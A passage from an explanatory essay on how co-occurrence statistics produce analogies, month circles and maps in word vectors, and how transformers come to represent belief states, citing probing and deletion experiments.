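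The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's context independently of the others. An attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, where half of all words have each value, two words that share the value co-occur 1 + s_k times as often as they otherwise would. If they differ, the factor is 1 − s_k. The ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence is the product of these factors over all the attributes:

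P(i, j) / [P(i) P(j)] = (1 ± s_1) × (1 ± s_2) × … × (1 ± s_d)

The ratio condition follows because *king* and *queen* differ only in gender, so every factor except the one for gender cancels in the ratio of p(χ | king) to p(χ | queen). The same factor remains in the ratio for *man* and *woman*.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write a_k for the value of attribute k in word i and b_k for its value in word j. Then

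PMI(i, j) = constant + γ_1 a_1 b_1 + γ_2 a_2 b_2 + … + γ_d a_d b_d

where γ_k = ½ log [(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]. Apart from the constant, this is exactly the product of two vectors whose coordinates are plus or minus √γ_k. Each attribute has its own coordinate, so changing one attribute moves every word by the same amount in the same direction. Analogies hold exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are. For an attribute that only a minority of words have, the formula gains a few terms, but the result is the same.

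### A worked example with four words

For example, two attributes, royal with a strength of 0.6 and female with a strength of 0.2, can define the four words *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*. *King* and *queen* are both royal but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance would predict. For *king* and *man* the figure is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and for *king* and *woman* it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

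The formula gives γ = 0.69 for royal and 0.20 for female, whose square roots are 0.83 and 0.45. The table's second column gives the resulting vectors, leaving out the constant. The third column gives the vectors for the same co-occurrence ratios without the logarithm.

| Word | With the logarithm | Without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| *man* | (−0.83, −0.45) | (−0.77, −0.45, 0.35) |
| *woman* | (−0.83, 0.45) | (−0.77, 0.45, −0.35) |
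| *king* | (0.83, −0.45) | (0.77, −0.45, −0.35) |
| *queen* | (0.83, 0.45) | (0.77, 0.45, 0.35) |
| *king* − *man* + *woman* | (0.83, 0.45) | (0.77, 0.45, −1.04) |

With the logarithm, the result is exactly *queen*. Without it, multiplying out (1 ± 0.6)(1 ± 0.2) gives an extra term of ±0.12 that depends on both attributes at once. This adds a third coordinate of ±0.35 (the square root of 0.12), which is positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *woman* and *king*. Going from *man* to *woman* therefore lowers this coordinate, while going from *king* to *queen* raises it. The third coordinate of *king* − *man* + *woman* is −1.04, and the sum lies 1.39 from *queen* but only 1.13 from *king*, which is now the nearest word. The usual analogy test would not reveal this failure, because it excludes *king* from the possible answers.

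In general, *king* replaces *queen* as the nearest word once the extra term is more than a third as strong as the female attribute. Here the extra term is 0.12 and the female attribute is 0.20, a ratio of 0.6. The M* table that Karkada and colleagues factorized falls between these two cases, because M* stays close to PMI for moderate ratios. For these four words, M* shrinks the third coordinate from 0.35 to 0.12, which makes *queen* the nearest word again.

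The example also shows why longer vectors can solve more analogies. If each vector had room for only one attribute, that attribute would be royal, because its eigenvalue is 2.77 and the one for female is 0.81. *King* and *queen* would then have identical vectors, so the gender analogy works only when there is room for the second attribute. When Korchinski and colleagues factorized co-occurrence tables from Wikipedia, accuracy likewise rose as they kept more eigenvectors. Accuracy was also higher for tables with the logarithm than for those without it.

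Real vocabularies don't contain every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues tested the effects of both problems in simulations with 12 attributes. They kept a random 15% of the words, which removes about 98% of the table, and multiplied the remaining entries by random noise. Accuracy was still excellent with vectors of at least 12 numbers. They also added a neutral value for words like "food", which is neither masculine nor feminine, and found that the direction separating the two genders remained.

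### Deleting the pairs

If the gender direction comes from attributes, it shouldn't depend on sentences that mention *king* and *queen* together. Alternatively, a model might learn the relation from phrases such as "the king and queen" and "men and women". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting such sentences and retraining the vectors.

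They trained CBOW, with vectors of 300 numbers, on 80% of a collection of about 3 billion words of web text. For each relation, they first deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so that *king* never appeared with *woman* or *man* either. This removed 2.8 million sentences for the family relation. To keep individual words about as frequent as before, they replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. The table shows accuracy on the semantic part of the Google test.

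| Relation | Full text | Pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality (*Greece*, *Greek*) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| All capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 33.6% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Average of the categories | 51.9% | 43.7% | 42.7% |

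Most of the accuracy remains, even in the strictest version. The results were similar on Wikipedia, where deleting the pairs lowered the average from 59.0% to 52.0%. On the semantic half of BATS, the test with more varied relations, deleting them from the web text lowered the average from 18.3% to 16.2%. The replacement sentences matter for some relations, such as people and their occupations (Plato and *philosopher*), where accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0% with strict deletion but only to 34.9% with replacement. Much of the larger drop therefore came from losing text about these people.

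However, accuracy for all capitals fell by more than a third when Chiang and colleagues deleted sentences containing both a country and its capital. In one of their examples, given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the program ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth. The vectors still led from a country to one of its large cities, but identified the capital less reliably. This fits Fournier and colleagues' finding that offsets for encyclopedic relations often reflect the separate region each category occupies more than a link between particular pairs.

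The experiment also deleted only the pairs on the test lists. The family list has 23 pairs, and the text presumably still contained sentences about monks and nuns. Training could have produced a gender direction from such pairs, but it must still have placed *queen* correctly along that direction without any sentence that contained both *queen* and *king*.

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion more directly on Wikipedia, by editing the co-occurrence table instead of the text. They set the PMI of each related pair to zero, which treats the two words as independent. Deleting sentences has a harsher effect because it makes related words appear together less often than they would by chance. Accuracy hardly changed with the edited table, even when they removed the pairs for all the relations at once.

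### Why the deletion does so little damage

Their explanation depends on the size of the eigenvalues, which reflect how much each pattern contributes to the table. In the attribute model, gender affects the entry for every pair of words, from *king* and *queen* to *duchess* and *beard*, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, 2^d. Removing the direct pairs changes only one entry in each row, the one for the word's opposite-gender counterpart. Korchinski and colleagues show that this can shift an eigenvalue by at most order √(2^d). With 20 attributes, 2^d is about a million and √(2^d) is about a thousand.

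The effect is already small with eight attributes, each with a strength of 0.5. The table then has 256 words and 65,536 entries, and the deletion affects 256 of those entries, or 0.4%. Each deleted entry has a PMI of 2.15, and each row has only one, so no eigenvalue can change by more than 2.15. The eigenvalue for gender is 140.6.

In this example, the deletion slightly strengthens the gender pattern, raising its eigenvalue to 142.8. *King* and *queen* co-occur often because they have everything except gender in common. Their direct co-occurrence makes them look alike, which weakens a direction that separates them. They fall on opposite sides because of how each co-occurs with other words.

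Real word lists cover an even smaller part of the table. The Wikipedia table had 100 million entries for its 10,000 words, and the 23 family pairs account for at most 46 of those entries. The argument is weaker for attributes that few words have, because their eigenvalues are smaller and may lie close to those of other patterns. A small change can then mix the patterns. This could be another reason why performance fell more on capitals than on nationalities in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, although they didn't test it.

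### What a parallelogram is evidence of

Sceptics are right that the regularity is entirely statistical. Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof uses only co-occurrence probabilities, and the attribute model produces perfect analogies from a table of numbers that describes nothing in the world. Every result in this section is consistent with the view that word vectors contain only statistics about text.

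But the deletion experiments count against a narrower version of this view, that the vectors store related pairs and retrieve them, because most of the analogies still work without the pairs. The vectors appear to have learned how *queen* co-occurs with thousands of other words, and *woman*, *actress* and *aunt* share part of that pattern. The shared part is a latent variable in the sense used earlier. The king and queen result is reasonable evidence that word vectors represent such variables, which here come entirely from pairwise counts.

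An attribute in this theory is anything that changes a word's contexts in a consistent way, even if it isn't part of the word's meaning. British and American spellings probably qualify, since *colour* and *color* differ in their neighbouring words much as *centre* and *center* do. Gender affects English text partly through grammar, because a writer who has mentioned a queen will soon write "she". We can't tell from a parallelogram how much of the gender direction comes from pronouns and how much from what people say about women and men.

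### Where the model fails

The attribute model predicts perfectly parallel offsets, but Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are much less regular. The theory explains the part the offsets share, but most of each offset is specific to its word pair.

One reason is that many words have several senses that share a single vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*", which makes sense to people but is unlikely to work as a vector analogy because all four words have many meanings. The effect can be large. If half of a word's occurrences have a sense unrelated to the other word in its pair, the other word appears near it half as often, which lowers log [p(x | y) × p(y | x)] by 0.69. This is nearly as large as the standard deviation of that quantity across the country and capital pairs in the full list, which is about 0.70.

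Attributes may also not be independent. In the model, being female has the same effect on the contexts of a royal word as on those of any other word. But the word *queen* also appears in text about chess and beehives, where words for women generally do not. Such interactions add a product term like the one in the worked example, but here the logarithm doesn't remove it. The rule from that example still applies, so *king* becomes the nearest word if the interaction is more than a third as strong as the effect of gender. This may be one reason programs so often return *king* when they are allowed to.

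Hierarchies break independence more systematically. An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, but the difference between birds and fish doesn't apply to plants, so the attributes can't combine freely. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) replace the list of attributes with a tree. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and observe that words closer together in the tree co-occur more often. From this they prove that the first eigenvector depends only on how general a word is, and that the next eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first. In their example, one eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

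Nava and Wyart found the same order in word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They avoided the problem of multiple senses by leaving out ambiguous words. Their result extends the statistical explanation to a model that predicts the next token, though only for the vectors it assigns to individual tokens.

Some properties, such as a month's season or a city's latitude, vary by degrees instead of dividing into two values or into branches. Nava and Wyart note that earlier work derived circles and maps for words with such properties, whereas binary attributes would give parallelograms.

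## Months, years and maps in word vectors and language models

Location and date vary by degrees, unlike the attributes behind the king and queen result, which take one of two values. The best-known evidence that models learn such properties from text comes from large language models.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through the models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. For time, they trained the probes to predict the year a historical figure died, the release date of a song, film or book, or the publication date of a New York Times headline.

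The table gives the probes' accuracy on names that were not in their training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Names | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
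| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. A more powerful, nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one, raising the 70B model's score for places worldwide from 0.911 to 0.926.

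A probe can also supply geography that the model lacks. If the activations record only which country a place is in, the probe can still learn from its training examples that French places lie near latitude 47 and Kenyan ones near the equator, and its predictions will look like a map. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. In the 70B model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

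They also intervened on single neurons in the 7B model. Setting one "time neuron" to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Zeroing one "space neuron" most damaged predictions about climate, and zeroing another mainly affected the word "Europe". So these neurons influence the output, but a neuron that distinguishes tropical places from others, or European ones from others, could have these effects without encoding coordinates.

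### Objections and an older map

In *Muddles about Models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Gurnee and Tegmark originally described their findings as evidence of "literal world models". Their later abstract refers more cautiously to basic ingredients of a world model. Marcus accepted the results but argued that a correlation between activations and locations is no substitute for a map. The probe had put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. His collaborator Ernest Davis bet that the model would not use these wrong positions if someone asked it for the distance between two cities. Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet.

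Marcus added that the finding was not new. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already estimated the positions of 50 large American cities from newspaper text. They measured how similar the contexts of each pair of cities were using latent semantic analysis, the method of counting and compressing that Landauer and Dumais had applied to vocabulary. A second program then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. With text from the Wall Street Journal, positions along one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61, and positions along the other correlated with latitude at 0.32. For two other newspapers, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.44.

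These are weak correlations. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. But the newspaper method used no coordinates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probes learned from thousands of them. Without coordinates, the method also could not distinguish north from south, so its map could equally well have come out upside down or as a mirror image. Counting how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other gave similar correlations, 0.36 and 0.32, though this required a trillion words of text.

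Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing spatial structure through maps and language*, applied the method to a fictional place, estimating the locations of cities in Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Recovering a map from text therefore doesn't prove that the names on it refer to real places.

Gurnee and Tegmark replied that work like the 2009 study covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This did not settle how much of their own, much better map came from the same source.

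### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map or calendar can arise from counts of how often pairs of words occur together. They start from the premise that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. For example, "March" and "April" co-occur about as strongly as "October" and "November". They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the strength of their co-occurrence about the same.

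In an invented co-occurrence table, the entry is 1.00 for a month with itself and 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.12 for months that are one to six months apart. December and January count as one month apart. Word vectors consist of the table's strongest eigenvectors, each of which gives every month a score.

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month m the score cos(30° × m), which completes one wave in a year. To test whether these scores form an eigenvector, multiply each entry in a month's row by the score of the other month and add up the results. Write C(s) for the entry at an interval of s months. The months s before and s after month m have the same entry, and their scores add up to

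cos(30°(m + s)) + cos(30°(m − s)) = 2 cos(30°s) × cos(30°m)

Every pair therefore contributes a multiple of cos(30°m), the score of month m itself. The whole row adds up to λ cos(30°m), where

λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos 30° + 2C(2) cos 60° + … + 2C(5) cos 150° + C(6) cos 180°

which is 2.05 in the example. The calculation returns the original scores multiplied by a constant, as an eigenvector requires. It works for sine scores too, with the same λ, and for waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year. Their eigenvalues are smaller, at 0.58 for two cycles and 0.38 for three. One more eigenvector gives every month the same score, and subtracting the average of the twelve vectors removes it.

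The two strongest remaining patterns are therefore the yearly cosine and sine. Word2vec approximately scales each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives the first two coordinates of each month.

| Month | First two coordinates | Six months later | First two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (0.58, 0.00) | July | (−0.58, 0.00) |
| February | (0.51, 0.29) | August | (−0.51, −0.29) |
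| March | (0.29, 0.51) | September | (−0.29, −0.51) |
| April | (0.00, 0.58) | October | (0.00, −0.58) |
| May | (−0.29, 0.51) | November | (0.29, −0.51) |
| June | (−0.51, 0.29) | December | (0.51, −0.29) |

All twelve points lie on a circle of radius 0.58. Neighbouring months are 0.30 apart, including December and January, and months half a year apart are 1.17 apart. Starting from a month other than January only rotates the circle. The next two coordinates trace a smaller circle, of radius 0.31, twice a year. Adding one of them to the plot bends the ring into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle.

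### Years, states and linear probes

Years have no wrap-around, since 1700 does not follow 2020. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years fades roughly exponentially with the gap between them. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit into the period a whole number of times. The first one rises from the early years towards the late ones, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. Later waves go up and down more often and add ripples to the curve. The size of the n-th wave is

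a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades and k_n is the frequency of the wave. Slow waves are therefore the largest, and short vectors keep them first.

This also explains why a linear probe can recover a date. The probe computes a weighted sum of coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a cyclic scale running from −1 to 1, the best single sine wave accounts for 61% of the variation in position. Two waves account for 76%, three for 83% and ten for 94%. Each sine is paired with a cosine, so ten waves take up 20 coordinates. With many coordinates, doubling their number roughly halves the squared error. On a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many coordinates, because the waves must cover both directions.

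Karkada and colleagues checked this on word vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020. They trained a probe on 60 of the years, tested it on 60 others and repeated this 100 times for each number of coordinates. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years rose sharply when the probe had as many coordinates as training examples, because it could then fit all the examples exactly, including their flaws. Penalising large weights, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with their probes, prevented this.

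The cyclic case also resolves part of Davis's objection about longitude. A probe trained to output the numbers 1 to 12 for the months would have to jump from 12 back to 1, even if the months lay on a perfect circle. Likewise, the break at 180 degrees comes from the numbers the probe has to predict, so it doesn't show that the model lacks a circular representation of longitude.

### Theory, word vectors and a language model

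To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They made word vectors by factorizing M*, the table that closely approximates what word2vec learns. They compared these vectors with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

The months form a circle and the years form a curve in the theory's predictions, in the word vectors and in Gemma. The researchers had little room to adjust the predictions, because they estimated the rate of fading from the counts and not from the shapes they wanted to explain. But most of the evidence is that the plots look alike, and the theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, though it predicts their relative sizes well.

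The exceptions are mostly easy to explain. "May" sits off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers the wars in such detail that those years are not interchangeable with others. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations although they are a century apart.

The predictions fit geography less well. For the 48 contiguous American states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and chose the parameters by eye. As predicted, the strongest patterns in word vectors vary gradually across the country. The same is true in Gemma, but only after setting aside the strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

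The mathematics covers only word vectors. Gemma has the same shapes, so pairwise counts probably influence them there too, but a transformer could also arrive at a circle in some other way. Gemma can also adjust a word's representation to its context, which word2vec can't do because its vectors are fixed. For example, the activation for "May" without any context stays off the circle through all the layers, but after "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place from layer to layer.

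### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Newspapers and encyclopedias often contain phrases like "from March to April", so the circle might simply reflect which months people mention together. Karkada and colleagues tested this in the same way that Korchinski and colleagues had tested analogies. They set the entry for every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero and left the months' co-occurrences with all other words unchanged. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although they edited only the table.

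With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers again left out "May" when they calculated the axes. The products of the month vectors were also close to the entries that the researchers had deleted.

This works only because the vectors are too short to reproduce the table. Vectors long enough to match every entry would give each pair of months a product of zero, so the months would not form a circle. Shorter vectors keep the patterns that many words share and use those patterns to fill in the missing entries, as compression raised the value for *scarf* and *sledge* in the earlier example.

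The pattern that fills in the months is the time of year. Karkada and colleagues point out that "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". They describe this with a latent variable t, the time of year that a text is about. Each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − t_i)]

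where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. The theory no longer has to assume the symmetry, which now follows from the latent variable.

Suppose g is a yearly cosine wave with a height of 0.8. A word is then 1.8 times as common as usual in its peak month and 0.2 times as common six months later. Two words that peak at the same time co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.00 times for words that peak three months apart and 0.68 times for words that peak six months apart. With 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, the yearly wave has an eigenvalue of about 160. Deleting the entries for the twelve months changes it by at most about 2.

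The actual edit affected 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Karkada and colleagues also tried a much smaller table, containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The program still recovered the order of the months, although their co-occurrences with one another were again missing. It failed when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

The circle reflects facts about the year that text records indirectly, such as when people ski, go to the beach and prepare for hurricanes, rather than memorized lists of months. It is stronger evidence of a latent variable than the king and queen result because it correctly predicts a whole set of missing entries, although the variable still comes entirely from pairwise counts.

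### How much of the map word vectors hold

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how accurately location and year of death can be predicted from ordinary word vectors. He trained the same kind of linear probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. Word2vec scored 0.54 for latitude, 0.57 for longitude and 0.42 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama-2 7B.

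Averaging the vectors for the words in a name puts word vectors at a disadvantage, since the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan" each reflect everyone with that name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to it and the articles linked with it. Pythia, in the table below, is a smaller language model than Llama-2 7B. All the scores are for places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

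| Vectors or model | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² for places and come close to Llama-2 on year of death, without processing the name at all. Their advantages are that each vector is already matched to the right Paris or Carl, and that their training text, Wikipedia, is also the source of the place names. Their typical error on places is twice Pythia's, but this is not apparent from R², which depends heavily on the largest errors.

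Barenholtz found that a probe can get a high R² with little geographic information. A program given only a place's country, which always answers with the average position of that country's places, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.36, compared with 0.07 for GloVe and 0.25 for the article vectors. When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every model and every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position. This test is harder than leaving out one country, because that country's neighbours remain in the training data.

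The words that help predict a place's location are often ordinary. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to those of American universities such as Purdue. A probe can use such words to estimate longitude, although they have more to do with the history of the British Empire than with distance.

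Llama-2 does seem to encode some information about where places lie within their countries. Barenholtz removed everything from its activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. But Llama-2 was trained on far more text than the word vectors were, so better co-occurrence counts might explain some of the difference.

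A linear probe that reads a map from a language model is therefore not evidence that the model has gone beyond pairwise statistics. Researchers still offer such results as evidence of more. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered presidential speeches by date using the difference between the vectors of early and late speeches. They took this as a further sign of "grounded representations that reflect the real world". The ordering is useful for searching archives, but vectors built from counts can produce one too.

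Co-occurrence counts contain the order of the months and a rough layout of the globe, because people often mention things together when they happen at the same time or in the same place. Marcus is right that this is not a map one could navigate by, but it is still information about the calendar and the Earth. This weakens the contrast with which Gurnee and Tegmark began, between "superficial statistics" and a representation of the world.

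### Telling a transformer from word2vec

A researcher could test whether a language model's map comes from pairwise word counts by changing the facts while holding those counts fixed. "Tarvik lies north of Oldmere" and "Oldmere lies north of Tarvik" contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbours, so word2vec learns the same thing from either. The researcher could give the model a few such sentences about invented towns, then apply a probe trained on real places. If the probe put the towns in the right order, and reversing the sentences reversed the order, the positions could not have come from pairwise counts.

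This would still leave Davis's question of whether the model uses the positions. His test was to pick a city that the probe misplaces and ask the model for distances. If the answers were correct, the model would not be relying on the position that the probe reads. But the mistake might lie in the probe, which has to learn to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. An intervention avoids this problem. The experimenter would move a city's activation a set distance east and predict how the model's answers about distances, directions and time zones should all change. The time-neuron experiment was a first step, but it changed only one kind of answer, the decade.

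The corresponding test for the months is arithmetic. Word2vec places November and April correctly on the circle but has no procedure for answering "What is five months after November?" Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which large language models use such wave-like representations to do these sums.

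## What the next-token objective rewards a model for learning

Word2vec can learn only from counts of which words occur together. A language model predicts the next token from all the preceding text, so it can lower its loss by using any information in that text, including information that only word order conveys.

In the March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands the "underlying reality" behind it. "It's not statistics," he continued. "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" He reasoned that a model has to compress the statistics of text, which requires understanding what in the world produces them. Because people's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, he expected a good enough predictor to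 work those out too.

### Two coins

A simple example shows how far the argument holds. Someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. She picks one at random and tosses that same coin repeatedly. The text to predict is the record of the tosses.

Someone picks one of two coins at random and records a series of tosses. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Before the first toss, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability that she holds the first coin is 0.9, so the best forecast of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two heads, the probability of the first coin is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the forecast rises to 0.89. On a long record, a predictor that always forecasts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that uses only the previous toss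 averages 0.47, and one that uses the whole record approaches 0.33, the loss of someone who knows which coin it is. The objective therefore rewards a model for inferring which coin is being tossed, even though the record never identifies it.

But tracking the coin takes very little. If n is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the odds in favour of the first coin are 9ⁿ to 1, and the best forecast of heads is

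(0.9 × 9ⁿ + 0.1) / (9ⁿ + 1)

A clerk who had never seen a coin could keep the running count and apply the formula. So tracking the latent variable is itself a statistical computation, and no further step turns the statistics into a model of the coin. This supports Sutskever's remark that "it is statistics", but makes "understand" seem too strong a word for what the best predictor has to do.

Text also cannot fully determine the "underlying reality" that produced it. Suppose there are no coins, and a computer keeps the count n and prints "heads" with the probability that the formula gives. It would produce every sequence exactly as often as the coins do, so a predictor could not tell the two apart from any amount of text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the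 same sequences. Perfect prediction requires only the distinctions that affect future text, so it does not require a model to tell such mechanisms apart.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers really learn to track hidden states. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the process but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, a list with the probability of each hidden state. For the coins, it is (0.9, 0.1) after one head. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule changes the belief state η to

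η′ = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

where T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

To predict as well as possible at every position, a model needs to keep everything in the past that bears on any part of the future. It therefore needs the whole belief state, even though different belief states can give the same forecast for the next token. One of the processes in the paper repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" must expect 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the same is true after "10". A model that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well. But if that digit is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the model would then predict badly.

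The proof of this applies to recurrent networks, which have to carry forward any information that later predictions require. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, so the proof doesn't cover it. Shai and colleagues hypothesized that the result holds for transformers too, and tested this.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the tokens, then fitted a linear probe from its 64 activations at each position to the correct belief state. The fractal appeared in the probe's output and sharpened as the transformer trained. It also appeared for inputs held out of the probe's training. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put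 every point near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

The second process bears more directly on co-occurrence. It emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and starts again. Any two of the three digits are independent, so a table of PMI values would contain only zeros, yet the first two together determine the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states in the transformer's activations with the true distances between belief states and found an R² of 0.95. When they used the distances between next-token forecasts instead of the true distances, R² was only 0.31.

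Pairwise counts can explain the months and much of the map, but not this result, because the transformer learned a latent variable that does not show up in any pair of tokens. However, the probe could read it only from the activations of all the layers together. The networks were also tiny, as were the processes, which had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For natural language, the full list of probabilities would be far too long to fit in a model's activations, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses the belief states it represents.

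In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined how a transformer computes belief states. Bayes' rule works through the text one token at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, handles all the earlier tokens at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, attention started from the average belief and added a separate correction for each earlier token. The size of the correction depended almost entirely on how far back the token was. In one version of the process, it was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back. This resembles the running count of heads and tails, except that older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. The result is also a fractal, but it differs from the one formed by the correct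 belief states, and the next part of the network reshapes it into something close to them.

### The same test on large language models

These transformers were trained only on the process they had to predict. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without further training. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F", each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models' training data is unlikely to have included them. Each language model had to infer from the prompt both how the process behaves and which state the process is in.

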